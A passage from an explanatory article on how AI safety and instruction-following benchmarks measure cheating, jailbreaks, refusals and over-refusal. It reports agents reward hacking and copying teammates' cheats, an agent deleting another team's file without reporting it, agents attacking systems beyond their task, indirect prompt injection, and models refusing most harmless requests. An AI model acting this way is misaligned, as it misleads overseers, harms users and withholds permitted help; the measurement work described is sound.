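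To learn what a change in accuracy implies about a change in refusals, researchers have to measure both changes. For example, they could fine-tune many models, record how much accuracy and refusals changed in each, and correlate the changes. In the invented table, this would have shown that refusals fell whenever accuracy rose.

### Cheating and safeguards in December 2026

The models Ren and colleagues tested are now more than two years old, and their main analysis excluded closed models for technical reasons. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It has results for current models on 17 safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) cheats to complete an ordinary task. Others measure how often a single jailbreak attempt gets past a model's safeguards and obtains help with chemical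 or biological weapons.

Cheating is an interesting test of the defence because there is reason to expect more capable models to cheat more. Developers have increasingly used reinforcement learning to make models better at complex tasks such as programming. The same training can also teach cheating, because it can lead a model to settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward, as NIST, the American standards agency, explains.

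In Gray Swan's results, lower is better throughout:

| Model | Runs with cheating | Chemical safeguards broken | Biological safeguards broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives cheating rates for more of the 20 models in the test. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs. Opus 5.5, which led the HLE-Diamond ranking of knowledge and reasoning in October, was therefore also among the more honest agents. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, cheated in 14.1% of runs. Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, far more than any Gemini 4 model. So far, the defence looks better than it did in 2024, since newer and stronger models cheat less.

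Other comparisons give less support to the idea that more capable models behave more safely. Gemini 4 Neon, like GPT-6.2 Astra, is a recent model from a leading developer, but it cheated ten times as often. Grok 4.7, a closed model, cheated in 50.9% of runs, more than any of the four open-weight models, which ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%. The models also rank differently depending on the hazard, so a single capability score can't predict every ranking. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, two Gemini 4 models resisted these attacks best, with failure rates of 2.3% and 2.5%.

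An earlier test gives a similar picture. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on how often five models tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, for example by searching for published solutions or attacking systems outside the task. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, gives the rates:

- GPT-5.4: 14.1%
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6%
- GPT-5.5: 11.4%
- Claude Opus 4.7: 9.1%
- Claude Mythos Preview: 7.8%

The three OpenAI models don't improve steadily from version to version, and with 475 runs for GPT-5.4 and probably as many for the others, the differences between them could easily be chance. The institute thought that cheating depends largely on the specific techniques developers use in training, including alignment training, and not on capability alone. Gray Swan's results are consistent with that. The sharp fall from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 could reflect better understanding or training by Anthropic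 against cheating, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

### How much 25 scenarios can show

Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. All the models face the same scenarios, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. This makes the test good at detecting large differences, such as how much more Grok 4.7 cheats than Claude Opus 5.5 on tasks like these.

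It is much weaker at ranking models that are close together. Faisal gives Opus 5.5 an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, and the upper end is close to Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0%. Repeating a scenario shows how consistently a model behaves in that situation, but adds no new situations. If the 25 scenarios count equally, a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%. A model that cheats in 4% of its runs of every scenario gets the same score. A company whose work resembles the one bad scenario could expect far more cheating from the first model.

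The interval also can't show whether the 25 scenarios resemble the jobs companies give agents, or whether the graders caught every cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that human inspection and judge models can be unreliable at detecting cheating, and instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

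How an agent behaves alone may not carry over to a team. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, and 34% did so even after an AI reviewer had rejected it.

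Most importantly, a cheating rate doesn't measure how often a model refuses harmful requests. An agent that cleans up a file store honestly may still write a fraudulent bank message when asked. The chemical and biological tests come closer to measuring refusals, but they cover only two narrow kinds of request, and both use jailbreaks. A model could do well on them and still agree to help with ordinary fraud, or refuse harmless questions about chemistry.

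## What a test of refusals has to measure

In the simplest test of refusals, a researcher sends a model a list of harmful requests and reports the percentage it refuses. A useless program that replied "I can't help with that" to every message would score 100%.

A refusal test therefore also needs harmless requests that the model should answer, on the same subjects as the harmful ones. If the harmful requests were about poisons and the harmless ones about holiday plans, a model could get full marks by refusing every question about poison, even though it would then refuse to tell a parent which houseplants are toxic to toddlers.

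### Two sets of requests and four outcomes

Suppose a researcher writes 200 harmful requests about fraud, poisons and burglary, and 200 harmless requests about the same subjects. Each response then falls into one of four cells:

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| 200 harmful requests | 180 correct refusals | 20 harmful answers |
| 200 harmless requests | 30 over-refusals | 170 correct answers |

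The refusal rate on the harmful set, R, is 180/200, or 90%. The answer rate on the harmless set, A, is 170/200, or 85%, so the over-refusal rate is 15%. The program that refuses everything has an R of 100% and an A of 0%.

Some researchers combine the two rates into Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing:

J = R + A − 1

The model in the table has a J of 0.90 + 0.85 − 1, or 0.75. J is zero for a model that refuses everything or answers everything, and it averages zero for one that refuses at random. J is positive only when a model refuses harmful requests more often than harmless ones.

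*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses J to compare 19 models on protein design. It contains 47 sets of three requests. Each set poses the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and one from a tightly regulated microbe or a toxin. Overall refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate.

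Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests that any well-aligned model should refuse. Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 both refused them every time, so both would get a perfect score on a test that contained only such requests. But the project's *RefusalBench* leaderboard shows that Kimi also refused 91% of the benign requests, while Grok refused 3%. When a laboratory uses a model to run a chain of design programs, a single unnecessary refusal can stop the whole chain.

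A larger test in biology found that models that refuse more hazardous requests often refuse more harmless ones too. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts write 398 requests that a model should refuse for general users and 144 that it should answer. They ran each request ten times on each of 52 models. Refusal rates on the hazardous set ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless set, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, the lowest rate of any model.

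The amount of over-refusal that comes with greater caution varies a lot, however. When Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro some weeks later, its refusal rate on the hazardous requests had risen by 28 percentage points, while its answer rate on the harmless ones had changed by no more than about 2 points. A developer can therefore make a system much more cautious about dangerous requests with almost no extra over-refusal, at least on the 144 harmless requests in this test.

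Researchers have worked on two-sided tests since 2023, when *XSTest* paired 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous with 200 similar requests that are unsafe. Current models do so well on it that a Stanford catalogue of benchmarks now marks it as saturated. *OR-Bench* followed in 2024 with about 80,000 prompts, divided into toxic requests and harmless ones that models tend to refuse. Across 32 models, those with stronger safety alignment tended to refuse more of the harmless requests.

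Also in 2024, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, in *HELM Safety*, averaged five existing tests to give each of 24 models a single score. Only XSTest tested both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three of the others consisted of harmful requests, and the fifth was a multiple-choice test of social bias. Despite the inclusion of XSTest, a program that refused everything would still average about 0.69 out of 1, with full marks on three tests, 200 out of 450 on XSTest and nothing on the bias test.

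### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis, the company behind the Intelligence Index, launched a Safety Index on 1 December 2026 (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). The index combines versions of four public tests (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) with AA-Safety-Adversarial, the company's own test of whether refusals hold when users try common ways around them. The launch covered 56 models.

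The index currently covers harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, including offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Artificial Analysis has postponed bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because it depends so much on context. It has also left non-consensual sexual imagery and malicious use of tools for later versions. Starting with the clearest cases makes the labels easier to defend, but a good score is then little evidence of how a model handles cases where people disagree.

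Each model's score is a mean of its refusal rate on harmful tasks and its answer rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. Artificial Analysis gives the same reason for using both rates as above, that a model which refused everything would otherwise come first. For illustration, suppose the mean is an ordinary weighted average and refusals have a weight of two thirds. The model in the table above would then score

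(2/3 × 90) + (1/3 × 85) = 60 + 28.3 = 88.3

With the same illustrative weight, a program that refused everything would score 66.7 and one that answered everything would score 33.3. Including harmless requests keeps the first program from getting the top score, but it can still outscore a real model. In its first BioTIER run, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the hazardous requests. Even if it answered every harmless one, it would score 63.7.

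A weighted harmonic mean would avoid this, because it falls to zero when either rate is zero. But it still wouldn't show which kind of mistake a model makes, and buyers differ in which kind they can tolerate. Someone building a homework helper for children and someone building an assistant for toxicologists might reasonably choose different models with the same score, so the two rates are more useful than any single number made from them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both rates for a new model, Beam, on BioTIER. Beam refused 64.6% of the hazardous requests, second among 13 models, and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones, slightly fewer than the others.

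### What has to be fixed before the rate means anything

A refusal rate depends first on what the test's makers consider harmful. Kaiyom and colleagues illustrate XSTest's harmful requests with a user who has lost the keys to a truck and wants to start it anyway. They treat an answer about bypassing the ignition as a mistake, but the user may own the truck. RefusalBench has a similar problem because its highest-risk requests keep a legitimate research purpose. One asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be a first step towards an antidote. The paper's J still counts refusing these requests as correct. The leaderboard avoids the problem by computing J from the 15 clearly dangerous requests.

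The right response can also depend on who is asking. BioTIER contains 398 hazardous requests, 149 of which concern methods that Marshall and colleagues would make available to verified researchers. A model should refuse these 149 requests when it serves the public but answer them when it serves a vetted virology laboratory.

Even with an agreed definition, an average over many subjects, such as a 95% refusal rate on hazardous biology requests, can hide a weakness in one of them. A single BioTIER theme, which the paper does not name for safety reasons, accounted for 42% to 45% of the requests that each of the four most cautious models wrongly answered. Most of the 52 models answered every request in that theme.

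The choice of harmless requests matters just as much. Ten of the 24 themes in BioTIER's harmless set are deliberately close to the boundary, and most of the over-refusals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 came from such themes. Sonnet 4.6's answer rate of 76.3% therefore means that it is often too strict with questions that sound alarming, not that it refuses a quarter of the questions ordinary biology students ask.

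Wording can change the result for the same request. Kaiyom and colleagues compared nine models on HarmBench's plain requests and on versions that a program had altered to get past refusals. Scores were 25.9% lower on the altered versions on average, and the models' ranking changed. GPT-4 Turbo scored higher than GPT-4o mini on the plain requests, 0.898 to 0.849, but lower on the altered ones, 0.602 to 0.765. Although these models are old, researchers should still report the two scores separately, because plain requests test what happens when an ordinary user asks for something harmful, while altered ones test what a determined user can get.

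A determined user can also try more than once. GPT-6.2 Astra's failure rate of 1.4% in Gray Swan's chemical test is for a single attempt, so it doesn't measure how often a user who keeps trying would succeed. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 would be 1 − 0.986⁵⁰, or about 51%. Real attempts are not independent, since a safeguard that stops one version of a request will often stop the next, so the true figure could be much lower.

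A test of refusals also has to include conversations of several turns, because a single-turn test can't detect refusals that weaken as the conversation continues. AILuminate, the safety benchmark of the industry consortium MLCommons, uses single prompts, and MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists the lack of sustained conversations among its limitations. According to *A Safety Report*, models that accept images as well as text often fail because their refusals weaken over several turns. GPT-5.2 gave safe responses in 97.24% of adversarial tests of this sort, while Gemini 3 Pro fell to about 60% on one of them.

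If a model's safety training examples are mostly in English, it may refuse a request in English but fulfil the same request in another language. Testers therefore can't assume that a refusal rate measured on English prompts holds for other languages without testing them.

Finally, most products add a hidden instruction, the system prompt, before the user's message. Weidener and colleagues tested five models with four versions of a system prompt. The refusal rates of the two Claude models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, but those of the other three varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points. A test's results are therefore very hard to interpret if its system prompt is unpublished.

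### Refusals by the model and by a filter

A user can't always tell what produced a refusal. The model may have written it, or a separate program may have blocked the request before it reached the model or blocked the answer afterwards. BioTIER counts both kinds as refusals but records which kind each one was.

This record explains why Gemini 3.1 Pro became so much more cautious between its two runs. At first, the model wrote all the refusals itself. By July 2026, almost all of them were blocks by Google's system. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) interprets this as a new or stricter filter rather than a change in the model's behaviour.

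SecureBio, the non-profit that built BioTIER, has since found two changes in these rates, both caused by filters outside the models. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless requests on 29 October 2026 and 56.7% a week later, while refusing about 99% of the hazardous ones throughout. Grok 4.7's refusal rate on the hazardous set fell from 88.5% to about 80% in a month. All 52 models in the original study answered far more of the harmless requests than Opus 5.5 did on 29 October, so over-refusal has not disappeared as models have improved.

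The combined rate is the right one for someone who only wants to use a product, provided it is recent, but not for judging whether fine-tuning or compression has damaged a model. If a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests, the combined refusal rate can't fall below 95%, even if the model itself no longer refuses anything. A company that downloads the model's weights gets no such filter unless it adds one. Researchers who want to study the model itself have to switch the filters off, or at least count the requests they block separately.

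Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters these have, but runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety filters. It does this deliberately to simulate what a motivated person could do, since such a person can run an open-weight model without a filter. The comparison is fair for that purpose, but a gap between a closed and an open-weight model on the index doesn't show that one developer trained its model better.

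### Labelling the answers

A person or a program has to decide which responses are refusals. Searching for stock phrases such as "I can't help" takes almost no compute and always gives the same label to the same text. OR-Bench uses this method for its published results.

A program that searches for refusal words fails when a model puts a polite disclaimer before harmful content. For example, a model asked for a text message that looks like it came from a bank might say that it cannot encourage fraud, then supply a message ready to send. The program finds "cannot" and records a refusal. Kaiyom and colleagues observed similar behaviour in Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo. Both models wrote an email persuading strangers to give their money to the sender, even though they acknowledged that it might be unethical.

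A phrase matcher can also make the opposite error and miss a refusal when a model declines in unusual words. Weidener and colleagues compared a matcher that reads the first 600 characters of a response with a panel of three judge models. The two agreed on 97.3% of 150 responses, and all four disagreements were hedged refusals that the matcher missed. That is a good result for such a simple program, but the responses were about protein design, and the sample may have contained no refusals that turned into help later on.

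A judge model can read the whole response and compare it with the request. BioTIER uses three small models from different companies and takes the majority label. It instructs them to decide only whether the response contains the specific information the user asked for. A full answer with a warning attached therefore counts as an answer, and general information in place of the requested details counts as a refusal. The three models agreed on about 96% of the responses they judged. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) leaves the judge even less room for interpretation by giving it four to seven yes-or-no questions written for each request.

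Judge models may refuse to grade some answers. When Kaiyom and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to grade one weak model's answers to HarmBench, it graded only 72.8% of them, while GPT-4o graded them all. Failures to grade were more common when the answers were more harmful, so dropping the ungraded answers would make the weak model look safer than it was.

Human raters can recognise harm that no rule covers, and researchers usually use them to check judge models. But they are slower and more expensive, and they also need to know which question to answer. The table below shows how three labelling methods would classify the same four responses to the request for a fraudulent bank message.

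| Response | Search for refusal phrases | Is the requested substance present? | Could the response do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | Refusal | Refusal | Safe |
| An apology, then a convincing message | Refusal | Answer | Harmful |
| An explanation of how to recognise such messages | Answer | Refusal | Safe |
| A garbled message that would fool nobody | Answer | Answer | Safe |

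When a model complies with a harmful request but writes a garbled message, the message passes as safe. This matters when researchers compare a model before and after training. If fine-tuning improves the model's writing, more of its messages will be convincing, and the harm rate will rise even though the model refuses just as often. Compression can lower the harm rate by making the model write worse. A separate label for failed attempts would reveal both effects.

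A test also has to label blank responses. BioTIER counts a blank as a refusal if none of the model's reasoning is recoverable, and *Beam Model Technical Report* does the same for successful calls that return no content. This is reasonable when a silent filter caused the blank, but if the service is unreliable, the test will count its faults as refusals.

Many responses are neither a refusal nor a full answer, so Weidener and colleagues used five labels instead of two. Judges labelled 52.8% of all responses as full compliance and 15.8% as partial compliance, in which the model does the task but leaves out something substantial. They labelled 29.1% as direct refusals, 1.1% as indirect refusals and 1.3% as non-responsive. The refusal rate is 30.2% if it includes only direct and indirect refusals, and 47.3% if it includes everything short of full compliance. Nine of the 18 frontier models often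 hedged but still helped with the highest-risk requests, and a test with only two labels would have to count those responses as either refusals or compliance.

### Safe completions

Partial answers have become more common by design. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced a safety training method called safe completions with GPT-5. Its earlier models had learned to judge the request and then either comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how this approach goes wrong with an example about setting off a firework composition from a distance. OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused a slightly more suspicious request for the same information.

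GPT-5 instead learned to judge its own answer. It first trained on examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out the dangerous details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests an alternative. Reinforcement learning then rewarded each response according to

reward = helpfulness × safety

where both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose a request could serve either a student or a bomber. A complete answer with dangerous details might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which gives a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, and a safe overview 0.6 and 1, for 0.6. (These scores are invented.) The multiplication means that a model can't make up for a dangerous answer by being more helpful, but also that it earns little by refusing when it could have said something useful.

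Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe overall when it was clearly harmless or malicious. It was slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. GPT-5 was 9 percentage points safer than o3 when the intent was unclear and 10 points safer when it was malicious. On a separate set of biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

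GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence for the method. In that experiment, the safe-completion version's largest gain in helpfulness, more than one point on a four-point scale, came on malicious requests. Part of that gain arose because a bare refusal gets the lowest mark on the scale and a refusal with safety advice gets a higher one. The safety results are harder to attribute to the scoring. Human raters who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged 90% of the safe-completion version's responses safe, compared with 87% of the other version's. They also found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

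Safe completions make the refusal rate much harder to interpret. Suppose an old model receives 100 requests with unclear intent, refuses 60 and answers 40 with dangerous details. Its successor refuses 20, answers 75 with a safe overview and answers 5 with dangerous details. The number of dangerous answers has fallen from 40 to 5, but the refusal rate has also fallen, from 60% to 20%, which looks like a safety regression. BioTIER's labelling rule would count the safe overviews as refusals, which would raise the new model's refusal rate to 95%.

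So a refusal rate is now informative mainly for requests that a model can't safely fulfil even in part. For other requests, researchers need to report how many answers contained something harmful, how serious the harm was and how useful the safe answers were. *ALTSTEER* (2026) has the model still refuse the same requests, but explain why and offer something constructive. A phrase matcher might miss some of these longer refusals, but a judge that checks whether the answer provides what was requested should still recognise them.

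### Harm that a refusal test can't detect

All these tests examine what a model writes in a chat, but models also control tools and machines, where refusing in words is only one way to avoid harm. In September 2026, the RoboHarm benchmark had three AI systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, control real robot arms and gave them five deliberately hazardous tasks. Popular AI's *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task. Some of the other trials may have ended harmlessly because the robot was clumsy. Still, so few refusals are a good reason not to assume that a model that often refuses in chat will also refuse when it controls a robot.

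An agent can do harm during an ordinary task without being given a harmful request to refuse. In Gray Swan's tests, an agent that was asked only to free up space deleted another team's file. A refusal test would have classed that request as harmless and counted the agent's willingness to help as correct. Gray Swan could detect the problem only by checking what the agent did to the files.

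## What a test of instruction following has to measure

Most requests are harmless, and users who make them mainly want the model to do what they asked. Someone who asks for a summary in under 100 words with no bullet points has made three demands. A program can check two of them by counting words and looking for bullet characters, but only a reader can tell whether the text is a good summary. The best-known tests focus on demands that a program can check, so a model can score highly and still do the main task badly.

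### Instructions that a program can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which uses 25 types of instruction that a short program can verify, such as a minimum number of words, a required keyword, a reply in capital letters or a ban on commas. Zhou, Lu and colleagues added one to three random instructions to each simple request in a set. They then used a language model to remove illogical combinations and reword the rest, and checked every prompt by hand, ending with 541 prompts.

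IFEval measures both the share of instructions a model follows and the share of prompts in which it follows every instruction. Suppose a model follows the only instruction in one prompt and two of the three instructions in another. Its instruction-level score is 75%, because it followed three of four instructions. Its prompt-level score is 50%, because it followed every instruction in only one of the two prompts.

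Marking can also be strict or loose. If a user asks for an email ending "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, the asterisks used for bold make a simple text comparison fail. Loose marking therefore checks eight versions of each response, including one without formatting marks, one without the first line and one without the last. The response passes if any version does. This prevents an opening such as "Sure, here it is:" from causing a failure, but it can also pass a response that is too long, because removing a line brings it under the limit.

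GPT-4 had these four scores in November 2023:

| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with every instruction followed | 76.9% | 79.3% |
| Individual instructions followed | 83.6% | 85.4% |

A paper that reports "85% on IFEval" therefore has to state which of the four it means.

None of the four shows whether the answer is right. One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of 487 words. The program only counts the words, so a short answer with the wrong name passes.

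### Constraints that models have not practised

By 2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had trained their models on the same 25 types of instruction that IFEval tests. They built IFBench from 58 new types, which they attached to 300 unreleased requests from real users. One type requires two statements for every question in the response. Leading models of the time, including Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench.

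Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the gap between the two tests to overfitting, meaning the models had learned IFEval's constraints and not the general skill. The gap alone is weak evidence for this, because they also chose IFBench's constraints to be challenging. They provide stronger evidence in an experiment where they trained a model on IFEval's constraints but with different numbers, for example limits of 20 to 40 sentences where the test used 1 to 20. This model consistently scored lower than models trained on the test's range or a wider one, so at least part of what it learned was tied to the numbers it was trained on.

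Scores on IFBench have since risen a lot. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* has Grok 4.3 in first place with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. Artificial Analysis removed the test from its Intelligence Index in June 2026.

Alibaba Cloud published both scores alongside MMLU-Pro when it released Qwen3.5, for models that have mostly been superseded:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | IFBench |
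|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.8 | 93.5 | 70.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 87.8 | 92.6 | 76.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.4 | 94.8 | 75.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1 | 93.9 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 85.7 | 93.4 | 70.9 |

Scores on IFEval now barely differ between these models. The much smaller Qwen3.5-27B scores 95.0, according to its model card, which is higher than any model in the table. Scores on IFBench still differ, and they rank the models in a different order from MMLU-Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 leads GPT-5.2 by 2.1 points on MMLU-Pro but scores 17.4 points lower on IFBench. Alibaba makes Qwen, so its figures for its own models deserve more caution than its comparison of two rivals.

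A high IFBench score doesn't guarantee a useful answer either. Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever its response passed the constraint checks. This raised its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6 but lowered its score on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares whole answers, from 33.5 to 21.3. If a user asks for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, a model trained this way tends to follow the rule even when that makes the recipe worse. Its MMLU score fell by only 2.3 points, so someone looking only at the knowledge and instruction scores would have missed how much worse the answers had become.

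### Several constraints at once

Real requests often contain more constraints than the one or two in a typical IFBench prompt. If a model meets each of n constraints with probability p, and success on one has no effect on the others, then

P(all n met) = pⁿ

If a model has a 0.9 probability of meeting each constraint, independently of the others, it meets all of them about 66% of the time when there are four (0.9⁴) and about 35% of the time when there are ten. A model that seems reliable on single instructions would therefore fail most requests that contain ten.

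However, the constraints are unlikely to be fully independent. The model would meet all four 60% of the time if the four failures never occurred in the same response, and 90% of the time if they always occurred together. Researchers therefore have to test the combination directly.

In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote conversations of 4 to 10 user turns, placed one to three constraints from IFBench in different turns, and scored only the final response. They kept a task only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 met every constraint in at least one of eight attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 14 models, but it met every constraint in only 48.4% of the 1,245 tasks. The average across the models was 25.1%.

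Most models succeeded about a third as often on tasks with three constraints as on tasks with one. A model that passed 41% of the single-constraint tasks would therefore pass about 14% of the three-constraint tasks. If the constraints were independent, it would pass only 0.41³, or 7%. Failures may have clustered in the harder conversations, which would raise the pass rate above 7%. The filter may also have removed many of the hardest combinations.

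The ranking of models is less reliable than these overall results because Xu and colleagues let the closed models reason before answering but switched reasoning off for nearly all the open-weight ones. Switching it on raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6%.

Difficulty also depends on how much of the response a constraint covers. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) asked models to draft documents. Some tasks gave an outline and applied each constraint to one section, such as requiring the history section to be in German. Others gave no outline and applied every constraint to the whole document. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 on the tasks with an outline and 0.71 on those without, although the tasks without an outline had far fewer constraints. GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model, averaged 0.59 with an outline and 0.71 without, so a test with only whole-document constraints would have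 made the two models look equal.

Goldstein and colleagues also score whether each section contains the required content, so a model can't do well by meeting only the formatting rules. But automatically generated constraints can be strange. One sample task requires a section in German that uses the word "tournament" at least three times, although a German writer would normally use "Turnier".

### Knowledge questions with an added instruction

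IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions but not whether its answer is right, while an ordinary knowledge test checks mainly the answer. Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024) checked both at once in *KCIF*. They took multiple-choice questions from five datasets, including MMLU-Pro and the maths test MathQA, and added one simple instruction to each. For instance, a model had to work out that the missing word in a sentence was "desks" and then print it in alternating capitals, as "DeSkS".

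The 13 instruction types fall into five categories: changing the letters of the answer, adding one to a numerical answer, reformatting the answer, editing a list of the wrong options, and building a string from all the options. Models could reason before giving their final output. A program then compared that output with the only correct string, so no judge model was needed.

Murthy and colleagues compared each result with the model's score when it only had to give the letter of the right option. The table gives that score and the change from it for three of their models:

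| What the model had to print | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of the right option (score) | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Text of the right option | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.04 |
| That text with its letters changed | −0.32 | −0.39 | −0.50 |
| A numerical answer plus one | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.25 |
| The answer reformatted or extended | −0.37 | −0.41 | −0.31 |
| An edited list of wrong options | −0.28 | −0.39 | −0.27 |
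| A string built from all the options | −0.18 | −0.45 | −0.18 |

Across the five categories, GPT-4o's score fell by an average of 0.29, or 36% of its starting score. The paper gives Llama 3.1 405B's average fall as 41%, but the five figures in its table average 0.41, which is 49% of the starting score. By either figure, Llama lost more than GPT-4o, despite starting slightly higher. Some small models lost more than 80%.

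Because the questions stay the same, this design distinguishes not knowing an answer from knowing it but failing to follow an instruction about it. GPT-4o followed the letter-changing instructions on about 60% of the questions it could answer (0.49 divided by 0.81), assuming the added instructions didn't affect its knowledge of the answers.

The program also sorts wrong outputs by comparing them with mistakes that Murthy and colleagues anticipated. Suppose the options are "doors" and "desks", and the correct output is "DeSkS". An output of "desks" is an instruction error, "DoOrS" is a knowledge error, and "doors" is both. This method classified about 80% of the errors. The largest models made fewer knowledge errors but still made many instruction errors.

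Some of the instructions may test a skill rather than obedience. A token usually spans several letters, so a model may have trouble reversing a sentence even if it interprets the instruction correctly. This explains part of the fall for Qwen2.5 72B, whose average loss drops from 0.30 to 0.25 when the letter-changing category is left out. Leaving it out keeps GPT-4o's loss at 0.29 and Llama 405B's at about 0.41, so the difficulty of changing letters can't be the main explanation for those two. The check is rough, because the category also includes the easy task of printing the answer in capitals, and one of the list tasks involves picking out single characters.

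The numerical instructions apply only to questions from MathQA and MMLU-Pro, which may be harder than the average question behind the starting score. Some of the fall in score may therefore come from the difficulty of the questions rather than from having to add 1.

Murthy and colleagues also included instructions that should have had no effect, such as an instruction to write numbers in words on questions whose answers were already text. Large models still scored 10% to 15% lower on most of these. Since the instructions required no extra work, the added text itself must have distracted the models.

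The instructions were easy enough for people that two computer scientists who tried 75 examples got 74 and 71 right. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of these losses is now mostly of historical interest. The design is still useful, especially for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, because it shows whether the model has lost the answer or the ability to use it as instructed.

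### Instructions that need a reader

A short program can't check whether a reply suits a nervous ten-year-old or stays in character as a tour guide. The second half of ComplexIF covers such instructions with 1,471 tasks, each with a list of yes-or-no criteria (the median is six). Programs check about a fifth of the criteria, and judge models check the rest.

Xu and colleagues had three judges score the same responses. Changing the judge moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points, although the ranking of the models stayed nearly the same. A 5-point drop between two versions of a model therefore means little if the developer also changed the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 came first in this half of the test, but it had also written the tasks and criteria, produced the solutions used to decide which tasks to keep, and served as one of the three judges. Any of these roles could have given it an advantage.

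Judges also disagree with people. Goldstein and colleagues compared their judge with human raters and got an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is good enough to detect large differences between models, but the judge can easily be wrong about any single answer.

Even a perfect judge could check only the criteria on the list. If a user asks a model to shorten a cover letter and it cuts the only paragraph about relevant experience, the result follows the instruction but is unlikely to satisfy the user. A test can detect this kind of failure only if its makers anticipated it.

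### Instructions that last and change

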